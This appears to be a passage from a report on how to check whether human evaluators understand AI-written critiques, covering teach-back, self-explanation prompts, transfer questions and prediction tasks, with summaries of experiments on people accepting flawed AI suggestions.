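Teach-back can also fail people who do understand. Some are nervous, some leave out a step because it seems too obvious, and some are working in a second language. Suppose an evaluator writes: "Same person is in two sides. Computer knows the person and gives the old answer. New person has no old answer, so 92 is too high. Keep each person in one side." The English is much worse than Karl's, but the answer earns four marks outright. Only the second point is in doubt, because the evaluator hasn't said why the old answer is usually right. The tester should ask about this before withholding the mark, since someone who understands may take that step for granted.

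Just as a clinician can ask a patient to use an inhaler instead of describing how, a tester could give the evaluator a list of ten patients with five scans each and ask them to sort the scans into a training set and a test set that would give a fair result. Putting all of each patient's scans in the same set shows, without any written explanation, that the evaluator knows how to fix the problem, but not that they know why the fix works, because "keep patients together" is easy to learn as a rule. Letting people answer in their first language or draw the steps keeps more of the reasoning visible, but it requires a marker who can follow the answer.

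How strict to be depends on whether it is worse to pass an evaluator who has not understood or to fail one who has. If a failed teach-back only leads to another explanation, failing someone who understood wastes a few minutes. If it disqualifies the evaluator's verdict, the tester loses a sound judgment, and will tend to lose more of them from people who write slowly or in a second language. In that case, the tester would do well to offer a second kind of check before deciding that the person has not understood.

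## Self-explanation prompts and written justifications

Unlike in teach-back, people in self-explanation explain the material only to themselves. For an evaluator, the prompt might be a box under the critique where they write the reason for their verdict. This is much easier to run than teach-back because no tester has to be there to listen and reply.

Writing in the box may help the evaluator understand the flaw, and it leaves a record that someone else can use to judge whether they did. Most research on self-explanation concerns the first of these uses, and a prompt that works well for one may not work for the other. For example, an evaluator might work out the whole problem with the scan study while writing, but put down only "same patients, so score too high".

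### How explaining helps people learn

In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to say what they understood as they studied worked examples in a physics textbook. The examples listed the steps without the reasons for them. The four who did best on later problems got 82% correct and had offered an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four. But the better students may have explained more because they were already better at physics.

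In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth-graders explain each of 101 sentences about the circulatory system as they read. Ten others read the text twice without prompts. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the unprompted group. On the harder questions, which required students to go beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The prompted students also spent about twice as long on the text, which may explain some of their advantage.

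Explaining seems to help partly because it makes readers supply what a text leaves out. In Chi and colleagues' study, students read that a wall called the septum divides the heart, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One student added that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which the passage didn't include. The researchers counted only additions like this, not paraphrases, as self-explanations. For the scan critique, the equivalent addition is that one patient's scans usually share a diagnosis.

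Explaining also helps readers notice when a text conflicts with what they already think. Another student thought that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he explained the sentence to himself and corrected his belief. About a quarter of the students' self-explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to harm their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that, because the text was always correct, later sentences exposed the mistakes.

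An evaluator can't assume that a critique is correct. If it conflicts with what they believe about the study, they have to find out which is mistaken. A conscientious reader who trusts the critique as they would a textbook could give up a belief that was right.

### The average effect and the type of prompt

The largest general meta-analysis of self-explanation, by Bisra and colleagues in 2018, combined 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. People who received prompts learned more than those who did not by 0.55 standard deviations (*g*, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the others. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results for different kinds of prompt, including these:

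| What the prompt asked for | Effect (*g*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step and explain the prediction | 1.37 | 1 |
| Explain the meaning of a named concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain one's own planning or performance | 0.19 (not statistically significant) | 3 |

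A box where evaluators justify their verdicts belongs in the fifth row, which has one of the smaller effects. But the studies differed in many other ways, and the only well-supported difference between prompt types was that prompts about concepts worked better than prompts about one's own planning or performance. The result for predictions comes from a single study.

The average effect of self-explanation prompts was 0.67 when the comparison group received no extra explanation, but 0.35 when it received a ready-made one. A ready-made explanation therefore provides some of the benefit without a prompt, and a critique that spelled out the missing step might do the same. Extra time may also explain part of the effect, which was 0.72 in studies where the prompted group spent longer on the task and 0.41 in the five where both groups took about the same time, although this difference could be due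 to chance.

According to *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a growing number of studies have found that self-explanation prompts improve some aspects of learning but reduce others. An evaluator who concentrates on explaining one complaint might pay less attention to the rest of the study. Evaluators also can't easily tell whether a prompt has helped them, because self-explaining has not reliably improved people's judgments of their own comprehension, and trying to explain one thing can lower their confidence that they understand other things.

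### Three prompts for the scan critique

The table shows how Karl, who accepted the scan critique without following it, and Rosa, who understood it, might respond to three prompts.

| Prompt | What Karl can take from the critique | What Rosa can add |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain this critique." | The same patients are in both sets, so the score partly reflects recognising them | The classifier matches a scan to earlier scans of the same person and repeats their diagnosis |
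| "Why would the score be lower if the critique is right?" | Part of the 92% comes from recognising patients | New patients have no earlier scans to match, so the classifier loses that help |
| "What would make this critique wrong?" | It would be wrong if the sets had no patients in common | It would also be wrong if a patient's diagnosis varied from scan to scan, because recognising the patient would then be no help |

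Karl can answer the first prompt completely by echoing the text. Another weakness is that it asks for the critic's account rather than what the evaluator believes. Chi and colleagues describe a student who had read about blood clots and, when asked how a cut heals, correctly said that platelets form a scab. Asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He could repeat the textbook's explanation while still holding his old one. Similarly, Karl might explain the critique well and still believe that any random split is fair.

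The second prompt is better because it asks for a cause, but it gives away the direction of the error, and Karl can still answer it with half a sentence from the critique. A marker would have to require him to explain how recognising a patient leads to getting the diagnosis right.

The third prompt is the hardest to answer by echoing the critique, because the critique doesn't say when it would be false. Karl can still answer by adding "not" to the critique's first claim. To rule this out, the prompt could add: "Suppose the same patients really are in both sets. Could the 92% still be a fair estimate for new patients?" The third prompt also gives evaluators a reason to look at the work itself. If the methods section says that the team assigned each patient to only one set, the critic has misread it. An evaluator who is only explaining the critique may never check.

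There is little evidence on whether such questions improve verdicts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan, which resembles asking what the critique depends on. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

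People prompted to look for assumptions overlooked errors less often than those who answered the "what if" question. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither group differed reliably from people who had no prompt. An adjusted analysis of accuracy put the assumptions group last, but it also reversed which tasks were hard, so right and wrong answers may have been swapped. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is a reason not to choose prompts based on evaluators' preferences.

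### Requiring a reason for each decision

The most relevant experiment on written reasons took place in a university data science course. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students spend 20 minutes writing a proposal to analyse educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, which are much like short critiques. Four were sound. The other four were flawed by design:

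- one cited a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- one recommended an irrelevant source of data
- one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results
- one proposed a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section

The researchers checked a random sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. All the students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

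In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a randomly chosen 64 of them also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students, and their acceptance rate was lower for all four kinds of flaw. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

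Separate decisions alone made little difference to how many students accepted every suggestion. In a further group of 62 students, who could accept the whole list at once, 32% did so. Among students who had to make eight separate decisions without giving reasons, 31% accepted everything. Among those who also had to give reasons, 16% did, though the difference between 31% and 16% fell just short of statistical significance.

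Suppose there are 100 sound and 100 flawed suggestions. Students who gave no reasons would accept 81 sound and 65 flawed ones, so about 55% of what they accepted would be sound. Students who gave reasons would accept 86 sound and 41 flawed ones, so the share would be about 68%. Half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than an evaluator would normally face. If only one in ten were flawed and students accepted each kind at the same rates as before, the share would be about 92% for students who gave no reasons and 95% for those who did.

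Even the students who gave reasons might not do better than someone who trusts a good critic. They rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions and 14% of the sound ones, a ratio of about 4.2. If a critic is right 86.2% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, judging each critique beats accepting them all only if this ratio exceeds about six. At the students' rates, those who gave reasons would be right about such a critic 82% of the time and those who didn't 75%, compared with 86% for Karl, who accepts everything. The comparison is rough because people may behave differently when errors are rarer, and a student may reject a sound suggestion as a matter of taste, whereas a critique is usually either right or wrong.

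### What the reasons revealed

The 64 students wrote 256 reasons for their decisions on flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues sorted these into themes. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave vague approval as the reason, such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, without considering the evidence suggested. Seven of those who accepted the unsuitable structure repeated the suggestion's claim that it would improve flow or readability.

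Many students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 of the 64 pointed out a factual problem with the invented theory or its references. Twenty-four objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked why they would offer evidence against their own side. These students made the right decision, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real theory that contradicted their argument. Students did better on the illogical conclusion, where 22 identified the faulty logic. They could see that mistake in the suggestion itself, but they had to know the literature or look up the reference to detect that it was made up.

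The students' written reasons add information to their decisions, but they can be hard to interpret. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which could be the conclusion of a careful assessment or a way to fill the box. A vague reason like this doesn't show whether the student understood, but a specific reason that the suggestion didn't supply is good evidence that they did.

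Reading such answers also takes skill and time. The researcher who did most of the sorting often had to reread a student's proposal to understand a short reason, and took precautions against crediting students with noticing a flaw just because the researcher already knew about it. Any marker who has the correct answer runs the same risk. Chi and colleagues spent an extra 200 hours on a fine-grained analysis of what their 14 prompted students had said. Checking answers against a short list of points for each critique would take far less time, though someone would still have to write the list.

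### Understanding, effort or caution

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show why requiring reasons worked. Students spent longer on the decisions when they had to give reasons, with a median of 297 seconds compared with 121 among those who didn't accept every suggestion. A request for reasons may also hint that something is wrong. Suspicion alone should have made students reject more sound suggestions too, but they didn't, so they must have become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Closer reading could have achieved this even if writing the reasons added nothing, and the reasons show that students often told the two apart without identifying the flaw.

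In an earlier experiment, an interruption alone made people less likely to follow wrong advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, features that make people stop and think before they accept advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with explanations, and its advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice at once, while others had to wait 30 seconds for it, make their own choice first or click a button to ask for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to pause.

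Nobody in that experiment had to write a reason, yet acceptance of wrong advice fell by 16 percentage points, so a fall in acceptance is not evidence of understanding. Overall, people found the right ingredient about as often with the interruptions (57%) as without them (56%). Their success rate rose from 8% to 27% on the questions where the AI was wrong, which implies that it fell from about 72% to 67% where the AI was right. These last two figures are approximate because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but they suggest that people became somewhat warier of all advice.

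Tao and colleagues found no such loss on sound suggestions, so writing reasons may do more than pausing. But the two experiments used very different tasks, and neither compared the methods directly. Tao and colleagues propose a better test, in which a control group writes something equally long that does not involve evaluating the suggestions.

Neither method helps everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues found that the interruptions mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Knowledge probably matters as well. The students who recognised the invented theory as false often did so because they knew the real ones, and asking people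 to write down their reasons doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

### How a prompt changes what it measures

Chi and colleagues distinguish self-explaining from thinking aloud, a research method in which people report their thoughts as they solve a problem. Thinking aloud is supposed to leave people's reasoning unchanged, whereas self-explaining changes it by making them reflect and draw new inferences. A good written reason therefore shows what an evaluator understood once they had to give one, and they may have understood much less when they finished reading the critique.

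This effect is welcome if the aim is better verdicts, but it causes trouble when an organisation prompts only a sample of verdicts and uses them to judge the rest. Suppose it asks for reasons on one verdict in ten, and its evaluators behave like the students in the experiment. The organisation would conclude from the sample that they accept 41% of flawed suggestions, when they actually accept 65% in the other nine-tenths.

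The organisation could ask for reasons every time, or it could record a verdict before the prompt appears and let the evaluator revise it afterwards. The first verdict would show how evaluators judge without help, and any change would show what the prompt added. But people who have already committed to a verdict may use their written reasons to defend it, and after a few critiques they will expect the prompt.

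## Transfer questions

Written reasons are slow to mark, and an evaluator can take much of the wording from the critique. A transfer question, which asks about a new case, largely avoids both problems. The critique doesn't contain the answer, and the tester decides it beforehand, so marking takes seconds. But good transfer questions are hard to write, because people can give the right answer for a bad reason, and people who understand the flaw can still fail to notice that it applies to the new case.

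### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying something learned in one situation to a different one. Psychologists call it near when the situations are similar and far when they have little in common, but they differ on how similar the situations must be for transfer to count as near. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* gives a change of test format as an example of near transfer. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, the near-transfer questions described patients with new complaints who needed the same treatments as the patients in the lesson.

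Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this kind of vagueness for a century of unresolved argument about whether far transfer happens. They proposed nine dimensions on which two situations can differ. Three concern what the person carries over: the kind of skill, how the tester measures a change in performance, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social situation, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. They argued that a single figure for the size of far transfer would be misleading, because there is good evidence for transfer under some conditions and none yet for others.

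On these dimensions, a question about a speech study straight after the scan critique tests only moderately far transfer. The subject has changed from images to sound, but the evaluator is still at the same desk, answering a written question they know is a test. Reviewing a real speech study two months later is further away in time and purpose, and nobody will remind the evaluator of the scans. Someone who passes the test may still miss the flaw in that review, so a tester should record what the questions changed and what they left the same.

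### What a new case adds to a recall question

Karl can say what the training and test scans had in common because he read it in the critique, but the critique doesn't contain the answer for a new study. To work that out, he needs a situation model of what the classifier could learn from the training data and whether that would help it with new people. Two ways of learning can therefore produce equal scores on a memory test but quite different scores on a transfer test, as *Rethinking transfer* points out.

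*A Special Issue Introduction* (Little and Bjork, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort made-up words into animals and plants. The rule was that animals ended in "k", like "blasimark", and plants ended in "t", like "spaksvot". The researchers then asked about new words such as "blasimart". People who said they had memorised the words tended to call it an animal, because it looks like "blasimark". People who said they had looked for a rule tended to call it a plant. A test on the original words might well have found no difference between the two groups.

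Little and Bjork also report that children who had learned that some animals hide by mimicry were better at applying this to new cases if they understood the reason for it than if they had only memorised it. This is closer to what a tester wants to know about an evaluator, though a rule about camouflage is much simpler than an argument about data.

### Six cases for the scan critique

The table describes six invented studies. For each one, the evaluator answers yes or no to the question "Does the way the team divided its data make its score misleading?"

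| Case | What the team did | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Split 30 recordings from each of 40 speakers at random, by recording, and claims that its disease detector will work on new speakers | Yes |
| Single scans | Took one scan from each of 1,000 patients who had several on file, split these scans at random, and claims that its classifier will work on new patients | No |
| Skin photos | Used five photos of each of 300 patients, assigned the patients at random so that all of a patient's photos went into one set, and makes the same claim | No |
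| Voice commands | Trained an app on 200 owners' recordings from March, tested it on the same owners' recordings from April, and claims only that it works for these owners | No |
| House prices | Trained a model on sales from 2022 and 2024, tested it on sales from 2023, and claims that it can forecast next year's prices. No house appears twice | Yes |
| Deleted names | Responded to the scan critique by deleting names and patient numbers from the files and splitting the scans at random again | Yes |

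The speech study has the original flaw in another field. The studies of single scans, skin photos and voice commands are look-alikes, which share features with the flawed scan study but not its flaw. In the voice-command study, the same people are in both sets, but the team makes a claim only about people whose voice data the app already has, so the app is supposed to recognise them.

The house-price study has a related flaw that is not in the critique. The model was trained on sales made after the test period, but a model forecasting next year's prices won't have later sales to train on. As with the scans, the model had help in the test that it won't have in use. An evaluator may miss this because they know little about forecasting, so the question is better used to measure how far their understanding extends than to decide whether they pass.

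Deleting the names doesn't fix the problem, because the classifier recognises patients by features such as the shape of their ribs. An evaluator who thinks the classifier relies on names will accept this repair. The tester could add a team that fixes the problem by splitting its data again by patient, so that people don't learn that every repair fails.

Two or three specialists should answer all the questions independently before anyone uses them, and the tester should drop any they disagree on. Specialists disputed some of the planted flaws in the study by Ebadian and colleagues, and if a question had a disputed answer, some of the people who had thought hardest about it would be marked wrong.

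### Why look-alikes matter most

The next table shows how Karl would do on the six cases if he had taken a simple rule from the critique instead of its reasoning. Under each of the three possible rules, he calls a study flawed if the condition in the column heading holds, and sound otherwise.

| Case | Repeated people are mentioned | The split is random | The same people are in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
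| Speech | right | right | right |
| Single scans | wrong | wrong | right |
| Skin photos | wrong | wrong | right |
| Voice commands | wrong | right | wrong |
| House prices | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Deleted names | right | right | right |
| Total right | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without the three look-alikes, each rule would be right in two of the three cases, and an evaluator who called every study flawed would be right in all three. Adding the look-alikes makes the rule "repeated people are mentioned, so it is flawed" fail three more times. The rule fails on the single-scan case only because the description mentions that the patients had several scans on file. Without that detail, Karl would find no repeated people and correctly call the study sound.

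A good look-alike therefore keeps the features that a careless reader reacts to and changes the one fact that matters, as "blasimart" does. Little and Bjork cite research in which surface similarities misled physics undergraduates when problems used different principles, while graduate students readily saw which problems shared a principle. Newcomers to a field are likely to make the same mistake with critiques.

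### Lucky guesses and wrong rules

An evaluator who guesses on five yes/no questions has about a 3% chance of getting them all right ((1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32). If the tester allows one mistake, there are five more ways to pass, and the chance rises to 6 in 32, or about 19%. A five-question test therefore screens out nearly all guessers only if it requires a perfect score, which can fail people who understand the flaw but misread a question.

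This arithmetic doesn't apply to people who follow a wrong rule, because their answers aren't random. Suppose a test has five questions, all of kinds that the rule "the same people are in both sets" answers correctly, such as the speech study and the skin photos. Of 100 evaluators, 50 understand the flaw and make no mistakes, 25 follow the rule and 25 guess. The first 50 pass, as do all 25 who follow the rule and about one guesser, so about a third of those who pass have not understood the flaw.

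Fifty more questions of the same kinds would remove the one lucky guesser but none of the 25 rule-followers. The voice-command study alone would remove all 25, because their rule gives a different answer there than a proper understanding would. When adding a question, the tester should ask which wrong rule it would expose. Some wrong rule will fit any set of questions, though, so testers can only exclude the ones they have thought of. Failed teach-backs and poor written reasons are good places to look for wrong rules, since they show which mistakes people make.

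### Asking for the answer and the reason

Science teachers have long had the same problem with students who get the right answer from a wrong idea. They use concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options are common misconceptions. In some of these tests, each question has one part for the answer and another for the reason, and students score only if both are right.

For the speech study, the second part might ask how the split could raise the score, with four options:

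- The classifier has already stored the test recordings.
- One speaker's recordings usually share a diagnosis, so recognising the voice gives away the answer.
- Speakers with many recordings count more than once in the average.
- The classifier has more training data than it needs.

The first option is the mistake of the earlier evaluator who thought the classifier had memorised the test scans. None of the options is only that the same speakers are in both sets, because Karl would choose it for resembling the critique.

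With four reasons to choose from, a guesser has a 1 in 8 chance on each question and about a 1 in 33,000 chance of getting all five right. Someone whose wrong rule produces the right yes/no answers still has to guess the reasons, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. The real chances are higher, since some options are easy to dismiss and a person who works out the reason for one study can reuse it for the next. Recognising a good reason is also easier than producing one. Little and Bjork describe a study in which people said they sometimes recognised or "just knew" the answer to a multiple-choice question and sometimes eliminated the other options.

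The tester could instead ask evaluators to write the reason themselves, but marking would take longer. As a compromise, the tester could require a written reason only for the look-alikes. The answer "No, because all of a patient's photos are in one set" is short and easy to mark, and the scan critique doesn't contain it. Little and Bjork also report that people learned more from multiple-choice questions when they had to justify their answers, so asking for reasons can change what the test measures, as self-explanation prompts do.

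### People who understand but do not notice

Someone can fail a transfer question despite having the knowledge to answer it. The classic evidence is Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), which asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

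Before seeing the tumour problem, 27 students memorised three stories. In one of them, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode under a large force. The general divides the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. Of the 12 students who then heard that one of the stories might help with the tumour, 11 (92%) found the solution. Only three of the other 15 (20%) did. Two of those three gave incomplete versions and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 points.

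When students memorised only the story about the general, 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% had found it by the end. In this line of research, about 10% of people typically solve the problem with no story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% succeed after a hint (Pedone, 2001). Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people with a hint did significantly better.

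Without the hint condition, most students would have seemed to have learned nothing useful from the story. The hint lets a tester distinguish three groups: people who use their knowledge unprompted, people who have it but don't think of using it, and people who can't apply it even when told to. To test an evaluator this way, the tester might first describe the speech study and ask only whether anything is wrong with it. If the evaluator finds nothing, the tester could add, "One of the critiques you read earlier may be relevant", and ask again.

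How much a success after the hint should count depends on the evaluator's job. Someone judging a critique of the speech study doesn't need to think of the flaw, because the critique names it. But someone who reviews studies without a critic's help has to notice flaws alone, and if they needed the hint in the test, they will probably let some flawed studies through. The yes/no question about the six cases is also a hint, because it directs attention to how the team divided its data. It tests whether evaluators can apply what they know, but it is a poor test of whether they would notice the flaw unprompted.

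Hints can also lead people to apply an idea where it doesn't work. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students proposed their own ways to capture the fortress and were then told to use that problem for ideas about the tumour. Of the 24 who had suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't help, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students were supposed to write down every idea, even ones they later rejected, so some may have known this. Still, a tester who gives a hint should give it for the look-alikes too, because otherwise evaluators can tell from the hint alone that the study is flawed.

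These failures are more likely the more the new case differs from the old one. In an experiment where everyone had a hint and could reread the story, 76% found at least part of the solution after reading about the attack. Only 49% did after reading a version in which the general divides the army to put on an impressive parade. A tester who doesn't want to fail people who understand should therefore start with cases fairly close to the original.

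These experiments used one problem that requires a creative idea. Spotting a flaw in a described study may be easier, so the percentages don't predict how well evaluators would do.

### A quiz for programmers who had AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, used a quiz to test how well programmers understood work they had just done with AI. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, with instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took the quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered seven concepts and required participants to explain principles, work out what a piece of code does and find errors.

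The AI group scored about 50% on average and the other group about 65%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, but it also reports 17. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

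The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned how the library works by fixing these errors themselves.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

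| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
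| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it worked in almost the same way as the four who delegated everything, yet scored more than twice as high. Someone who saw only the finished programs probably couldn't have told who understood the code. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table doesn't show that asking such questions would raise anyone else's score. It would be worth testing whether evaluators who question an AI critic understand its critiques better than those who only read them.

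The quiz measured some transfer, because people had to find errors in code they had not written. This was near transfer, within the same library and the same hour. People could answer other questions, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails, by remembering the instructions, and the overall score doesn't separate transfer from recall. The quiz didn't test whether people could use the ideas in another library, would remember them a month later, or would catch a mistake while reviewing an AI model's work. The last of these abilities matters most for an evaluator.

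*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the experiment to argue that automation is weakening human oversight of AI research. The experiment supports part of that argument by showing that people who let AI do unfamiliar work can finish it without learning what they would need to check it. But the participants were new to the library, and Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could for a flat fee. The result therefore doesn't show that experienced researchers lose understanding they already have.

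In one pilot study, participants scrolled between questions and used some to answer others, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz into separate pages. Someone could do the same with the six cases above, because the skin-photo study describes the correct repair for the scan study.

The other problem was cheating. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A tester who sends transfer questions to evaluators working alone should expect some to paste them into a chatbot, which could probably answer all six.

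## Prediction tasks

Transfer questions need an answer key, and whoever writes it may share the critic's mistake. Prediction tasks avoid this problem because predictions are checked against the actual outcome.

Researchers have mostly used prediction tasks to test whether people understand an AI model. Participants read an explanation of one of the model's answers and predict its answers to other questions. For someone judging a critique, it is more useful to predict how the criticised work will behave if the critique is right. In the scan study, the evaluator could forecast the classifier's accuracy once each patient's scans are all on the same side of the split. The team can run that split and measure the accuracy, so nobody has to take the critic's word for the result. Nearly all the experiments test predictions of a model's answers, though, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts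 like this one.

### Early experiments on predicting a model's answers

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggested two ways to test an explanation of a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to change it. Later researchers usually change the input themselves and ask the person what the model will answer, because this is easier to mark.

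In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 students predict models' outputs, read explanations and then predict the same outputs again. One model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were wrong in half of the forward-simulation cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

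Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. One listed the features that had influenced the output, and it raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. The other showed a similar example, and it raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points from 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one of them would look significant by chance alone. They also found no sign that students predicted better with explanations they had rated highly.

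Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether success at predicting an AI's decisions carries over to making good decisions with its help. Their simulated AI judged from photos of meals whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. It explained each decision either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. The 183 people who predicted its decisions were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation.

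Another 65 people received the AI's advice with explanations and made the decisions themselves. When the advice was wrong, they got 63% of the answers right if they saw similar meals, but 48% if they saw ingredients. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake that is easy to spot when photos of fries appear beside the churros. This difference had not appeared in the prediction task. People's opinions did not reflect it either, because most of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more.

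Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people must study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but can ignore the explanation when making their own. Similarly, an evaluator may think a critique through when they have to make a forecast, then read the next one much less carefully when they only have to give a verdict.

### Hong and Roth's experiment

These early experiments used explanations made of word lists, weights and examples. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the idea to explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. On this account, a good explanation lets the reader predict the model's answers on many other inputs, and those predictions are correct.

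*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with people and AI judges. It used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. A judge saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, the judge also saw the explanation.

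The human judges were 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Practice may account for part of both changes, because the study had no comparison group that repeated the task without explanations. Even so, confidence rose far more than accuracy. Similarly, in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people felt they understood a model until they saw how badly they had predicted it.

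Explanations seemed to help the AI judges much more than they helped people. On average, they raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. However, the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose, and much of the AI judges' gain came from declining less often.

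When GPT-4 wrote both the follow-up questions and the step-by-step explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% without the explanations to 81% with them. The judge guessed on 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, and its guesses were right 84% and 88% of the time, respectively. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the gain.

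The gain also depended on where the follow-up questions came from. Language models wrote some, and the researchers produced the others by editing the original question in a set way. The table shows the results for GPT-4's explanations.

| Follow-up question | People without explanations | People with explanations | Stronger AI judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 20 points |
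| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 17 points |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 19 points |
| Changes an assumption, such as "if France had a president instead of a king" | 36% | 40% | 22 points |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% | 1 point |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% | 20 points |
| Changes the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 22 points |

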